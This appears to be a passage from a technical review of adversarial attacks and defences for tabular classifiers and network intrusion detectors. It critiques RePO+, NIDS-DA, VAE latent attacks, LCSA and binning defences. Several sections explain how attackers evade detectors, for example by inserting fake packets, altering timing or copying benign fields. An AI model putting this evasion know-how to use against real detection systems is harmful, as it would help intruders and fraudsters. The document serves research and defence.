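Suppose records have four scaled fields that are always equal in benign traffic, and each mask leaves one field visible. A well-trained network copies the visible value into all four places. A benign record with 0.3 in every field scores zero. A malicious record of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9) scores $0.6^2/4=0.09$ if one of the first three fields is visible, and 0.27 if the last is visible. An ordinary autoencoder that had learned to copy its input would give the malicious record a score of zero.

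Random masks also cause false alarms, because a mask may hide the fields that the network needs to rebuild a benign record. An improved version, RePO+, therefore scores each record under 100 different masks, divides the scores into five groups of 20, and adds together the lowest score from each group. If one mask in five gives some benign record a misleadingly high score, 20 independent masks will all do so only about once in 100 trillion trials. The malicious record in the example almost certainly gets 0.09 from every group, or 0.45 in total.

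RePO+ raises an alarm when this total exceeds a threshold. Taking the lowest scores helps an attacker a little, since a record needs a low score under only one mask in each group.

Hashemi and Keller built one version for packets and one for flows. The packet version uses 29 fields, such as ports, lengths and the time since the previous packet. It adds the same fields from the previous 19 packets between the same two machines, for a total of 580 inputs. Each mask leaves about 145 of them visible.

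### Where the gains of 29% and 45% come from

The data came from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which staged twelve kinds of attack on a test network over one working week. Hashemi and Keller trained RePO on Monday's traffic, which was all benign, and tested it on the other four days. They left out web attacks because detecting them requires reading the packets' contents. The detection rates below are averages over the remaining eleven kinds, so a rare attack counts as much as DoS Hulk, which made up 48% of the malicious packets.

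| Test | False-alarm rate | RePO+ | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets, ordinary attacks | 1% | 34.8% | Kitsune-AE 5.7%, Kitsune-GMM 0.4% |
| Flows, ordinary attacks | 1% | 25.5% | BiGAN 15.1%, DAGMM 4.9% |
| Packets, adversarial attacks | 10% | 62.1% | Kitsune-GMM 16.6% |
| Flows, adversarial attacks | 10% | 47.0% | BiGAN 35.7%, DAGMM 35.2% |

Kitsune-AE combines several ordinary autoencoders, and Kitsune-GMM replaces them with a Gaussian mixture model. BiGAN uses a GAN, and DAGMM combines neural networks with a Gaussian mixture model.

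The improvements claimed in the abstract are up to 29% on ordinary traffic and 45% on adversarial traffic. These are percentage-point differences for the packet version, against Kitsune-AE and Kitsune-GMM respectively. On flows, the gains over the best competing method were only 10 and 11 points.

RePO+ still missed about two-thirds of ordinary malicious packets at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its higher detection rate on adversarial packets reflects a looser threshold, set at a 10% false-alarm rate, where flagging packets at random would catch 10% of them. Hashemi and Keller loosened the threshold because the other detectors caught so few malicious packets at 1% that an attacker had almost no detections to evade. This makes the comparison between detectors more informative, but it doesn't show how well RePO+ detects adversarial traffic at a false-alarm rate that a security team might accept.

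### An attacker with a copy of the detector

The attacker in this experiment has a copy of RePO+ and knows all its parameters. Whenever a malicious packet would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a series of changes:

1. Change the delay before the packet, or split it into several packets.
2. If that fails, insert a fake packet that the detector reads but the victim's machine doesn't process.
3. If that fails too, send the packet unchanged.

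The attacker's only option for packets that the victim sends back is to insert a fake packet before them. The search was slow, so Hashemi and Keller applied it only to the first 25,000 packets of each attack. The search lowered the average detection rate of RePO+ by 2.4 percentage points and that of Kitsune-GMM by 26.7.

This is a better test than most tabular defences have had. The attacker attacks the detector directly, which is the only model in the system, and a sender can make every change on a real network without breaking its protocols.

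The evaluation tests the random masks less thoroughly. The attacker keeps a change as soon as it fools the local copy, but the deployed detector draws different masks and may give the same packet a higher score. Hashemi and Keller count this as an advantage of RePO+. A stronger attacker would score each candidate under many sets of masks and send only those that nearly always pass. Carlini and Wagner used a similar approach to beat MagNet's random choice of autoencoder, attacking 32 autoencoders of their own. The attacker also handles one packet at a time, although each packet affects the scores of the next 19. Planning several packets together might work better, so the worst case for RePO+ is probably below 62%.

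### What a threshold costs

The usual way to set an alarm threshold is to score benign records and choose a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. Adversarial records may be so rare that false alarms still outnumber real detections.

Suppose a system checks one million records a day and 100 of them are adversarial. It detects 90% of the adversarial records and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. Staff then get 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of records are adversarial, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of alerts that are real is

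$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}$$

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Hashemi and Keller cite this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, as their reason for testing at low false-alarm rates. Their four days of test traffic contained about 39 million benign packets, so a 1% rate means almost 100,000 false alarms a day, and a 10% rate means about a million. Grouping the alarms by connection would reduce the number to review, but probably not enough at the 10% rate.

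Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes undetected. In the four-field example, the odd field can differ from the others by up to 0.28 without an alarm when the threshold on the combined score is 0.10, and by up to 0.40 when it is 0.20.

### NIDS-DA and the fields an attacker is free to change

*NIDS-DA* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes an autoencoder that looks for adversarial alterations. *基于深度学习的NIDS对抗样本检测与防御技术* (袁, 2025), a seminar presentation from the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes how the autoencoder works.

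NIDS-DA divides the fields of a network record into functional ones, which the attack needs in order to work, and non-functional ones. A denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a machine with traffic, depends on timing and protocol but not on the number of failed logins. An attacker who wants the attack to keep working will therefore change only fields such as the login count. NIDS-DA trains its autoencoder only on the non-functional fields of benign records. A classifier checks each record first, and the autoencoder then checks those the classifier labels benign.

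The experiments used three standard intrusion datasets of 41,089 to 225,711 records each and five gradient attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. 袁 reports that the autoencoder caught every adversarial record. It also raised fewer false alarms on all three datasets than a version trained on every field. Rebuilding fewer fields reduced the reconstruction errors on benign records, and the threshold on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.0157 to 0.0025.

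NIDS-DA's perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because, according to 袁, its threshold is the average error on benign test records. If benign errors were spread evenly around that average, half the benign records would trigger an alarm. If they followed an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones, 37% would. The false-alarm rate can be low only if a few benign records have very large errors that pull the average up. In the example with a million records a day, even a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alerts.

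The attacker in these experiments had the training data but not the model's parameters. The attacks held the functional fields fixed and changed the others until a substitute classifier labelled the record benign. This procedure did not lower the autoencoder's error, so the result doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who could try to lower it by copying the non-functional fields of a real benign record, as far as the network allows.

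It's also unclear whether anyone could send the altered traffic. Keeping the functional fields fixed should preserve the purpose of the intrusion, but the adversarial attacks edit finished records and don't build packets that would produce the altered ones. The choice of functional fields relies partly on statistics, such as correlation with the label, which can't guarantee that the other fields are free to change. The functional fields also depend on the type of intrusion. For intrusions that try to gain remote access, they describe the content of the connection. A defender therefore has to decide which fields to watch before knowing what type of intrusion is coming.

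### Detecting altered packet timing

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two detectors for the PANDA attack. PANDA writes each packet as 235 bits and stacks 235 packets into a square black-and-white image. The first 32 columns hold the time since the previous packet, and the rest hold addresses, ports and length. PANDA trains its own autoencoder on benign images, then takes one FGSM step that changes only the timing columns.

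The first detector, the Residual Localisation Detector (RLD), measures how much of the autoencoder's error falls in those columns:

$$S=\frac{\text{error in the 32 timing columns}}{\text{error in all 235 columns}}$$

It flags an image if $S$ is at least 0.160, which is only slightly above the 0.136 that an evenly spread error would give. For traffic from internet-connected cameras, the average was about 0.04 before the attack and 0.32 after it. For ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another machine on the local network, the averages were much closer, at 0.12 and 0.19.

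The second detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), uses a small autoencoder trained only on timing features. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean traffic.

| Detector | Clean windows | False alarms | Altered windows | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLD | 39,058 | 2 | 39,058 | 111 |
| FPC | 1,342 | 1 | 1,342 | 19 |

RLD and FPC both have a published precision of over 99.9%, but only on a test in which half the windows (sequences of 235 packets) are adversarial. If a network had a million windows a day and 100 were adversarial, the same error rates would give about 50 false alerts a day for RLD and 745 for FPC. About two-thirds of RLD's alerts would then be real, but only 12% of FPC's. These estimates are rough because they rest on three false alarms in total. Bunzel and Siwakoti also give a clean score for ARP spoofing, which is an attack,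 so "clean" may mean unaltered rather than harmless. If so, false alarms could be more or less common on everyday traffic.

The overall detection rate also hides a clear failure on one smart light bulb, where RLD caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service-detection probes. RLD missed 111 windows in total, so these two cases included at most about 150 windows combined, too few to affect the average much.

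The most serious problem is that the attack loses most of its effect when converted into real traffic. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered images as packet files and read them back, the original detector's scores returned almost to their pre-attack levels. They explain that timestamps must be whole microseconds and can't run backwards. The size of the FGSM step may be another reason. A step of 0.5 either changes a bit to 0.5, which no packet can contain, or leaves it unchanged after clipping. A one-hot category with a value of 0.4 is invalid for the same reason.

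RLD was tested on the images in memory, so its near-perfect score may mainly show that values other than 0 and 1 are easy to detect. A simple check for such values might do as well. FPC worked on the saved files, which contain valid traffic, but most of that traffic no longer evaded the original detector.

The attack may also have moved records in the wrong direction. A record needs a low reconstruction error to look benign, but the published formula steps in the direction that increases the error, and the step size chosen in an appendix, 0.5, is the one at which the error peaks. This may just be a confusing choice of sign, because the original detector defines its score as the negative of the error. If the formula is meant as written, the attack made the traffic look more suspicious.

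Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the attacker doesn't know about either detector and leave adaptive attacks to future work. They acknowledge that an attacker who changed other fields and kept the timing close to normal might evade both detectors.

### Which attacks ordinary anomaly detectors catch

Both methods rely on knowing in advance which fields an attacker will change. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) tested general anomaly detectors on other kinds of table. The aim was to measure whether the values in an adversarial record fit together (coherence) and whether the record is consistent with how the model normally reaches its decisions.

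The experiments used 4,971 Twitter accounts labelled hateful or not (Hate), 83,978 intensive-care patients (ICU) and 54,825 video broadcasts (VideoTQ), with four tree-based classifiers for each dataset. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump queried the classifier repeatedly. Five other attacks each trained a neural network as a substitute and sent the finished record to the real classifier once. Four of these changed the fields that most affected a model's predictions, and the fifth chose fields at random.

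All the attacks left fixed fields unchanged and used only permitted values. In the ICU data, some fields depend on others through medical formulas that an attacker may not know, so regression models predicted suitable values for the dependent fields. These predictions make a record plausible but don't guarantee that it is possible.

One detector was an autoencoder that flagged records whose reconstruction error was more than two standard deviations above the average for benign records. The other was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that are separated from the rest after only a few splits. Both had false-alarm rates between 0.07% and 5%, depending on the dataset and class. The table gives the share of successful adversarial records that each detector flagged.

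| Attack | Hate: forest | Hate: autoencoder | ICU: forest | ICU: autoencoder | VideoTQ: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 50% | 95–97% | 50–78% | 25% at most |
| HopSkipJump | About 50% or less | About 50% or less | 20–30% | Rarely over 15% | Slightly lower |
| Substitute, random fields | 14–29% | 20–40% | 50–65% | Low | Near 0% |
| Substitute, important fields | 20% at most | 25% at most | Under 30% | Under 30% | Near 0% |

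The Boundary Attack was the easiest to detect on all three datasets, although the detectors flagged at most a quarter of its records on VideoTQ. It starts from a random record that may be far from the original. On Hate, the two query attacks changed about 103 of the 115 fields, while the substitute attacks changed about seven.

A detector can therefore reverse the ranking of the attacks. Against one of the ICU classifiers, the Boundary Attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 3% to 5% of its attempts would also have passed the isolation forest. The best substitute attack fooled the same classifier only 40.5% of the time, but the forest flagged fewer than 30% of the records that did so, which means at least 28% of attempts would have passed both. The substitute attack needs only one query, whereas the Boundary Attack needed about 900, and a bank or hospital might notice that many queries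 even without a detector.

On Hate, the autoencoder detected every attack in one of the two classes and none in the other, which averages to 50%. This average is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker who wants to move records in only one direction, such as from hateful to harmless, would be caught either every time or never.

The autoencoder may have done poorly on VideoTQ because its hidden layer has 64 units and VideoTQ has only 23 fields, so the network has enough room to copy its input. RePO's masks are meant to prevent this copying. It can't be the whole explanation, because the isolation forest also did badly on VideoTQ.

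Itzhakev and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class and compared each record with genuine records of the class the model assigned to it. For example, a loan applicant who lies to get approved may look normal among all applicants but unusual among approved ones. They also applied this idea to SHAP values, flagging a record if any field's contribution to the decision fell outside the range for its assigned class. For random forests on VideoTQ, this raised the detection rate for HopSkipJump from 0% to 87.6%.

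Some of that improvement is automatic, because the range for one class can't be wider than the range for all classes together. A narrower range flags more adversarial records but may also flag more genuine ones. For one substitute attack on the same random forest, however, the detection rate fell from 13.8% to zero with the class-specific check, which a narrower range alone can't explain. The two versions must have differed in some other way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using classes.

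None of the seven attacks used the detectors' scores, but the substitute attacks were designed to keep each altered record close to the original in the substitute network's internal representation. This generally encourages coherent records, which may have helped the attacks avoid detection. Generative models can encourage coherence more directly. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make adversarial traffic that closely resembles real data.

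## Attack records drawn from generative models

An attacker can also train a generative model to learn what genuine records look like. Detectors flag records that look different from genuine ones, so the attacker can then search only among records that should pass. In the earlier example of two fields that are always equal, the attacker would produce only records in which the fields match, and these get past both the purifier and the detector.

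### Searching through latent codes

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* applies this idea to tables that mix numbers and categories, using a VAE. The encoder turns each category into an embedding, a short list of learned numbers, which avoids the fixed distance of 1.41 between any two one-hot categories. It then compresses the record into a latent code of 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder assigns a probability to each category in a field and picks the most likely one, so every decoded record has exactly one category per field.

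The VAE's training loss has four parts:

$$\|x^{\text{num}}-\tilde{x}^{\text{num}}\|^2+L_{\text{cat}}(x^{\text{cat}},\tilde{x}^{\text{cat}})+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first two terms measure the decoder's error in reconstructing the numerical and categorical features. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the usual VAE penalty for codes that deviate from a standard normal distribution. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the loss of a small additional classifier that predicts the class from the code, and including it pushes the classes apart in the latent space.

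The attack on a record then works like this:

1. Encode the record, and take the average code $z$ that the encoder gives for it.
2. Start with no change to the code, $\delta=0$.
3. Decode $z+\delta$ into a record $\tilde{x}$, give it to the target classifier, and compute the cost below.
4. Adjust $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the cost. Repeat until $\delta$ barely changes, or for 300 steps.
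5. Decode the final code.

The cost adapts the C&W attack to the latent space:

$$\lambda\max\Big(Z(\tilde{x})_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z(\tilde{x})_i,\ 0\Big)+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

$Z(\tilde{x})_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, so the first term is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It reaches zero at the point where the predicted class is about to change.

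The setting $\lambda$ implicitly limits how far the search moves the code. Suppose the lead starts at $m$ and falls by $s$ for each unit the code moves. After a move of length $t$, the objective is $\lambda(m-st)+t^2$, which is lowest at $t=\lambda s/2$. The search therefore stops before the boundary whenever $m$ is greater than $\lambda s^2/2$. With $s=2$, $\lambda=1$ can overcome a lead of 2, but $\lambda=0.5$ can overcome only 1. The experiments on Adult show the same effect. Against a plain neural network, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average latent change from 0.45 to 0.85.

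The researchers tested the attack on six datasets, including Adult, German Credit and a set of 11,430 phishing and legitimate web addresses. They attacked a plain neural network, TabTransformer, and a soft decision tree, which replaces hard splits with probabilities to make the tree differentiable. The attacker had full access to each classifier and trained the VAE on the dataset's training and validation records.

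### Counting only the records that blend in

The paper judges attacks by their in-distribution success rate (IDSR), which is meant to count only records that fool the classifier and also look ordinary. A record is an outlier if its latent code is too far from the average code by Mahalanobis distance. If $O$ is the share of outliers, then

$$\text{IDSR}=\text{attack success rate}\times(1-O)$$

Suppose two attacks each alter 1,000 records:

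| Attack | Records that fool the classifier | Outliers | Success rate | IDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 900 | 95% | 9.5% |
| B | 600 | 50 | 60% | 57% |

Attack A leads on success rate but is far behind on IDSR. Ranking by IDSR would also reorder the attacks on Adult's FT-Transformer in *TabAttackBench*. C&W had the lowest success rate of the five attacks, at 31%, but its IDSR of 27% would put it second, behind DeepFool at 78%. BIM had a success rate of 92%, but its IDSR would be 2%.

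However, the product of the two rates may not match the share of records that meet both conditions. If an attack fools the classifier on 500 of 1,000 records and 500 are outliers, its IDSR is 25%. But if the attack fails on the other 500 because it hardly changes them, those records are not outliers. All 500 successes are then outliers, and no record fools the classifier without being one. Counting the records that meet both conditions would be just as easy and would avoid the problem.

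FGSM and PGD had outlier rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the dataset, and often had an IDSR of 0% despite a high success rate. The latent attack's success rate exceeded 95% in several of the 18 combinations of dataset and classifier, and its IDSR was the best or second best in all of them.

This comparison favours the latent attack in two ways. First, the outlier test uses the latent space of the attacker's own VAE, where the attack already kept its changes small. Second, FGSM and PGD could change each input by 0.5, which the paper describes as half the field's range, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed 1/30. Changing every field by half its range will produce strange records, although the paper also says that it scales numbers by their standard deviation, in which case 0.5 would be a much smaller change. DeepFool, which produced few outliers on Adult without any generative model,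 would have been a stronger baseline.

The published threshold also looks wrong. If codes follow a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, but the formula compares the unsquared distance with the chi-squared cut-off. For a code of 16 numbers, this would flag a record only at a distance of 26.3, when the correct limit is 5.1. If the software contains the same error, the true outlier rates are higher than reported for every attack.

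### The same attack in front of another detector

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, tested the latent attack with a detector unconnected to the VAE. They trained an isolation forest on benign records from each of five datasets and measured how many successful adversarial records it flagged.

| Dataset | PGD | CAPGD | Latent VAE attack | MoEvA2 | CaFA | LCSA |
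|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 70% | 61% | 48% | 38% | 33% | 19% |
| LCLD | 58% | 50% | 59% | 27% | 21% | 10% |
| CTU | 98% | 86% | 80% | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| WIDS | 90% | 79% | 93% | 61% | 63% | 34% |
| Malware | 75% | 62% | 55% | 48% | 40% | 23% |

The forest flagged between 48% and 93% of the latent attack's successes, and on two datasets it flagged slightly more of them than of PGD's. It flagged a smaller share of the successes of CaFA and MoEvA2, which use no generative model, on all five datasets. The percentages depend on the forest's threshold, so the ranking of the attacks is more informative. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, LCSA, and may have tuned the latent attack less carefully than its inventors would have. Even so, the result suggests that a record can be typical under one model of the data and anomalous under another.

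LCSA (Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack) uses a different kind of generative model. It learns a graph of which fields depend on which, and trains small networks to predict each field from the fields it depends on, called its parents. When the attack changes a parent, the change carries through to the fields below it:

$$\delta_j=\nu_j+f_j(\tilde{x}_{\text{parents}})-f_j(x_{\text{parents}})$$

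Here $\nu_j$ is the attacker's own change to field $j$, and the rest is the change in the field's predicted value. The attack averages the prediction over several trained models. In the earlier loan example, lowering the amount from 10,800 to 9,000 would lower the predicted instalment by about 50, which would then lower the ratio to income. The attacker doesn't have to write down either rule.

To test whether attacks preserve such dependencies, Zhou and colleagues made artificial tables from known equations, such as one field being twice another plus a little noise, and measured how far each altered record departed from those equations. The latent attack's departures were only 7% to 15% smaller than PGD's, depending on the table and the type of budget. On one table, with an L2 budget, the average departure was 1.42 for PGD, 1.28 for the latent attack and 0.14 for LCSA. Staying near genuine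 records in a VAE's latent space evidently doesn't guarantee that an attack preserves the dependencies between fields.

LCSA was also the most effective attack in 45 of 50 tests on the real datasets. With an L2 budget of 0.5, it cut TabTransformer's accuracy on URL from 93.6% to 2.1%, compared with 11.3% for CAPGD and 28.4% for the latent attack. But these tests also limited how unlikely a record could be according to LCSA's own learned models, which put the other attacks at a disadvantage.

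### Generators trained to attack

The latent attack runs a fresh search for every record. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, instead trained the generator itself to attack. It takes a genuine record as input in place of random noise and returns an altered one. Its training loss is

$$L_{\text{generator}}-\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+\beta\|\delta\|$$

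The first term is the model's ordinary loss, which for a GAN rewards records that the discriminator classifies as real. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the target classifier's loss, which the generator is trained to increase, and the last term penalises large changes. The four generators were TVAE (a VAE for tables) and three GANs (WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN).

This loss doesn't force the output to obey validity rules, so the researchers added a repair layer. The layer takes the rules as linear inequalities, $\sum_k w_kx_k+b\ge 0$, and an order in which to repair the fields. If a record breaks a rule, the layer makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. For example, a customer's average transaction can't exceed their largest one, so if a generator returns an average of 120 and a maximum of 100, the layer lowers the average or raises the maximum, depending on the order. In her blog post *Realistic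 Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, Dyrmishi prefers repair because it guarantees a valid record, which optimising with the rules in mind may not.

The layer can be used on finished records alone or during training too, because gradients can pass through it. The table shows results against RLN, a neural network, on datasets of phishing addresses (URL), intensive-care patients (WIDS), home-equity credit (Heloc) and faulty steel plates (FSP). The success rate is the share of all original records for which the attack produces a valid record, within the budget, that RLN misclassifies.

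| | URL | WIDS | Heloc | FSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered records | 4% | 19% | 28% | 24% |
| WGAN, no repair | 73% | 3% | 31% | 30% |
| WGAN, repair at the end | 73% | 7% | 93% | 70% |
| WGAN, repair during training | 52% | 17% | 46% | 73% |
| CPGD | 94% | 45% | 27% | 23% |
| CAPGD | 83% | 41% | 32% | 25% |
| MoEvA2 | 86% | 45% | 99% | 92% |

The paper gives the L2 budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. 0.5 is more likely to be correct, because the same group used it in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*.

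Repair raised the WGAN's success rate on Heloc from 31% to 93%. The gradient attacks barely raised the error rate on that dataset, so the WGAN found valid adversarial records that they missed. MoEvA2 found even more, and had or shared the highest success rate in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. CPGD did far better on URL than it had in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which supports the suspicion that its settings caused its poor results in that paper.

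Across all four generators, repair at the end raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, but many of these gains did not come from real attacks. On WIDS, repair raised CTGAN's success rate against RLN from 1% to 19%, which is exactly RLN's error rate on unaltered records. Without repair, CTGAN had done worse than an attacker who changed nothing, probably because most of its records were invalid, and repair only made up the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that only the WGAN consistently raised error rates, and it too failed on WIDS.

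The main advantage of a trained generator is speed. The WGAN took between one and 25 minutes to train, depending on the dataset and the repair layer, and then produced each set of attack records in 0.16 seconds or less. MoEvA2, by contrast, tries about 10,000 candidates for every record. But training the generator requires the classifier's gradients, so a fraudster without them would have to train it against a substitute classifier.

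### What a detector can still see

Because of these attacks, a low anomaly score is weak evidence that a record is genuine. On LCLD, the isolation forest missed 90% of LCSA's successful records and 79% of CaFA's, and neither attack used any information about the forest.

A detector based on reconstruction error may be easier to evade than the isolation forest. The latent attack's records come from an autoencoder, so a defender's autoencoder trained on similar data would probably reconstruct them well. A purifier would probably change them little, too. These are predictions, because neither the latent attack nor the adversarial generators were tested against a working generative defence. They targeted undefended classifiers, and the outlier test and the isolation forest only scored the records afterwards.

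An adaptive attacker would only need to add a penalty to the attack objective for detector scores above the threshold, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet. The results so far therefore don't show how a detector would perform in the worst case.

### Records that change before the attack starts

An autoencoder rarely reproduces a record exactly. The VAE in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* restored 98.6% of category values on Adult but only 73.9% on German Credit. German Credit has 11 categorical fields, so encoding and decoding a record changes about three of them on average, even with no perturbation ($\delta=0$). The attack's perturbation measure counts only the change to the latent code, not these errors. The attack also doesn't hold any field fixed, so the decoder can change an applicant's age. The attacker could copy back the original values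 of fields that should stay fixed, but they might no longer fit the rest of the record.

Some of the measured success may also come from these errors, because the success rate counts any wrong answer. A useful baseline would be the classifier's error rate on records that the VAE has encoded and decoded without an attack.

The attack is hard to confine to a few fields because one number in the code can affect many columns. On Adult, it changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 fields. Adding a penalty for the number of changed fields made almost no difference. A penalty on the total size of the changes cut the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the attack still changed an average of 4.6 fields.

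The VAE's quality also limits the attack. Every VAE-based attack in the study did poorly on German Credit, which the researchers attribute to the dataset having only 1,000 records. An attacker with a small leaked sample of a bank's records would probably have the same problem.

### When the new answer is right

The latent attack may also turn a record into a genuine member of another class. It was tested on datasets including Pendigits, where each record is the path of a pen writing a digit. If the attack starts from a 4 and moves the code until the decoder produces a 9, then 9 is the correct prediction, but it still counts as an error in the success rate. The extra classifier in the VAE may make this more likely, because it arranges the codes by class, and the easiest way to change the prediction may be to move towards real members of another class.

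A high success rate on ordinary-looking records should therefore raise some suspicion, because a classifier that is accurate on genuine records gets most ordinary records right. An attack that seems to fool it almost every time without leaving the data distribution must be either very good at finding the classifier's rare mistakes or changing the true class, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

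An attacker can reduce the ambiguity by using a generator that produces examples of a chosen class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, a 2018 paper on images, does this with a GAN, searching for images that the GAN generates for one class but the classifier assigns to another. The VAE attack on tables could have used a similar model, but the researchers considered this unnecessary because they weren't targeting a particular wrong class. Using such a model would reduce the ambiguity only to the extent that its examples really belonged to the chosen class.

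It would also not help against a loan applicant who lies, because the lie doesn't change the applicant's true class. An application copied field by field from a reliable borrower looks genuine, so no detector that sees only the form could catch it, but checking the applicant's payslips might.

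## A neural network initialised from a Bayesian network

In *Leveraging Generative Models for Combating Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Datasets*, Zhou and Zaidi (2023) use a generative model to set a neural classifier's starting weights, whereas detectors and purifiers keep one running alongside the classifier. Their defence, gD2A3, takes these weights from the probabilities in a Bayesian network. It extends the same group's earlier defence, D2A3, which works by sorting numbers into bins and has no generative model.

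### When binning an income helps

Zhou and Zaidi (2022), in *Discretization Inspired Defence Algorithm Against Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, replace each number with a one-hot code for the bin it falls into. Suppose a lender uses three income bins: under 45,000, from 45,000 to 60,000, and above 60,000. Two applicants overstate their income:

| True income | Stated income | Code for true income | Code for stated income |
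|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 56,000 | [0, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 0] |
| 44,900 | 45,100 | [1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0] |

The lie of 4,000 has no effect because the network receives the same code, but the lie of 200 moves the other applicant into a higher income band.

Zhou and Zaidi argue that binning breaks the linear relation between input and output that lets many small changes add up. But binning may only shift the weakness to inputs near the bin edges. In the earlier lender's model, income had a weight of 3 over a range of 200,000, so overstating it by 4,000 always added 0.06 to the score. Suppose a binned model follows the same trend with bins 15,000 wide, so that each step up adds 0.225. If incomes are spread evenly within the bins, an extra 4,000 moves 27% of applicants into the next bin, and 27% of 0.225 is 0.06. The average gain is unchanged, but it goes entirely to applicants within 4,000 of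 the next bin.

More fields make it easier to find an edge. With ten independent fields like this one, more than 95% of applicants have at least one field that the attacker can push into a better bin. An attacker who knows the edges can change only those fields, and one who doesn't can look for the edges by binary search, which narrows a range of 15,000 to about 15 in ten queries.

### D2A3 under three gradient attacks

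D2A3 combines binning with adversarial training. Zhou and Zaidi tried bins of equal width, bins with equal numbers of records, and bins chosen by the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which uses the class labels to place the edges. They tested the method on twelve numerical datasets, using a network with five hidden layers.

With MDL bins, the network was 91.8% accurate on unaltered records. FGSM changed its predictions for 0% of all attacked records, DeepFool for 2.5% and LowProFool for 3%. D2A3 also did better than thermometer encoding, an image defence that encodes a number by recording which thresholds it has passed. Leaving out adversarial training made the results only slightly worse, so most of the benefit apparently came from binning.

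All three attacks use gradients, however, and the gradient with respect to income is zero inside a bin, as it is between the splits of a decision tree, so FGSM returns the original record. If the attacker instead computes gradients with respect to the one-hot code, a small step produces fractions such as 0.9 and 0.1, which binning turns back into the original category.

Zhou and Zaidi gave the attacks full access to the network's parameters but do not describe adapting them to the bins. The FGSM result looks suspicious. Its step size was 0.1, and if that means a tenth of each field's range, the attack should have moved many values into a different bin. Even random changes of that size would normally flip a few borderline records. A success rate of zero suggests that the attack did not change the network's binned inputs, which is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to circumvent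 thermometer encoding in 2018.

A variant called D2A3N keeps the network's numerical inputs. It treats values very close to a bin edge as suspicious and replaces them with the nearest bin median. If the medians on either side of an edge at 45,000 are 38,000 and 52,000, the rule replaces a true value of 44,900 with 38,000 and a false value of 45,100 with 52,000. Falsifying the value by 200 therefore changes the network's input by 14,000.

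### A retest on 24 datasets

In *Improving neural network's robustness on tabular data with D-layers*, Xia, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) built binning into the network. D1-Layer learns the bin edges during training. D2-Layer recalculates them for every batch of records, including at test time, so that each bin holds an equal share of the batch. The researchers compared both layers with D2A3N without its adversarial training. The table gives average robust accuracy over 24 datasets, on which an undefended network had an average clean accuracy of 89%.

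| Defence | FGSM | LowProFool | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 24% | 26% |
| Adversarial training | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| D2A3N | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| D1-Layer | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| D2-Layer | 65% | 64% | 66% |

D2A3N was no longer clearly better than adversarial training, although it had been in the 2022 experiments. The new layers did better than both, but the test has the same weakness as before. Xia and colleagues present D2-Layer's lack of a gradient as an advantage because it makes gradient attacks ineffective, but this is gradient masking. To train D1-Layer, they copy the gradient unchanged through the binning step, and an attacker could do the same.

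The set-up may have been even weaker. Xia and colleagues describe altering the test set and then evaluating each trained model on it. If they used the same altered records for every model, most of the defences were tested only against attacks designed for a different network.

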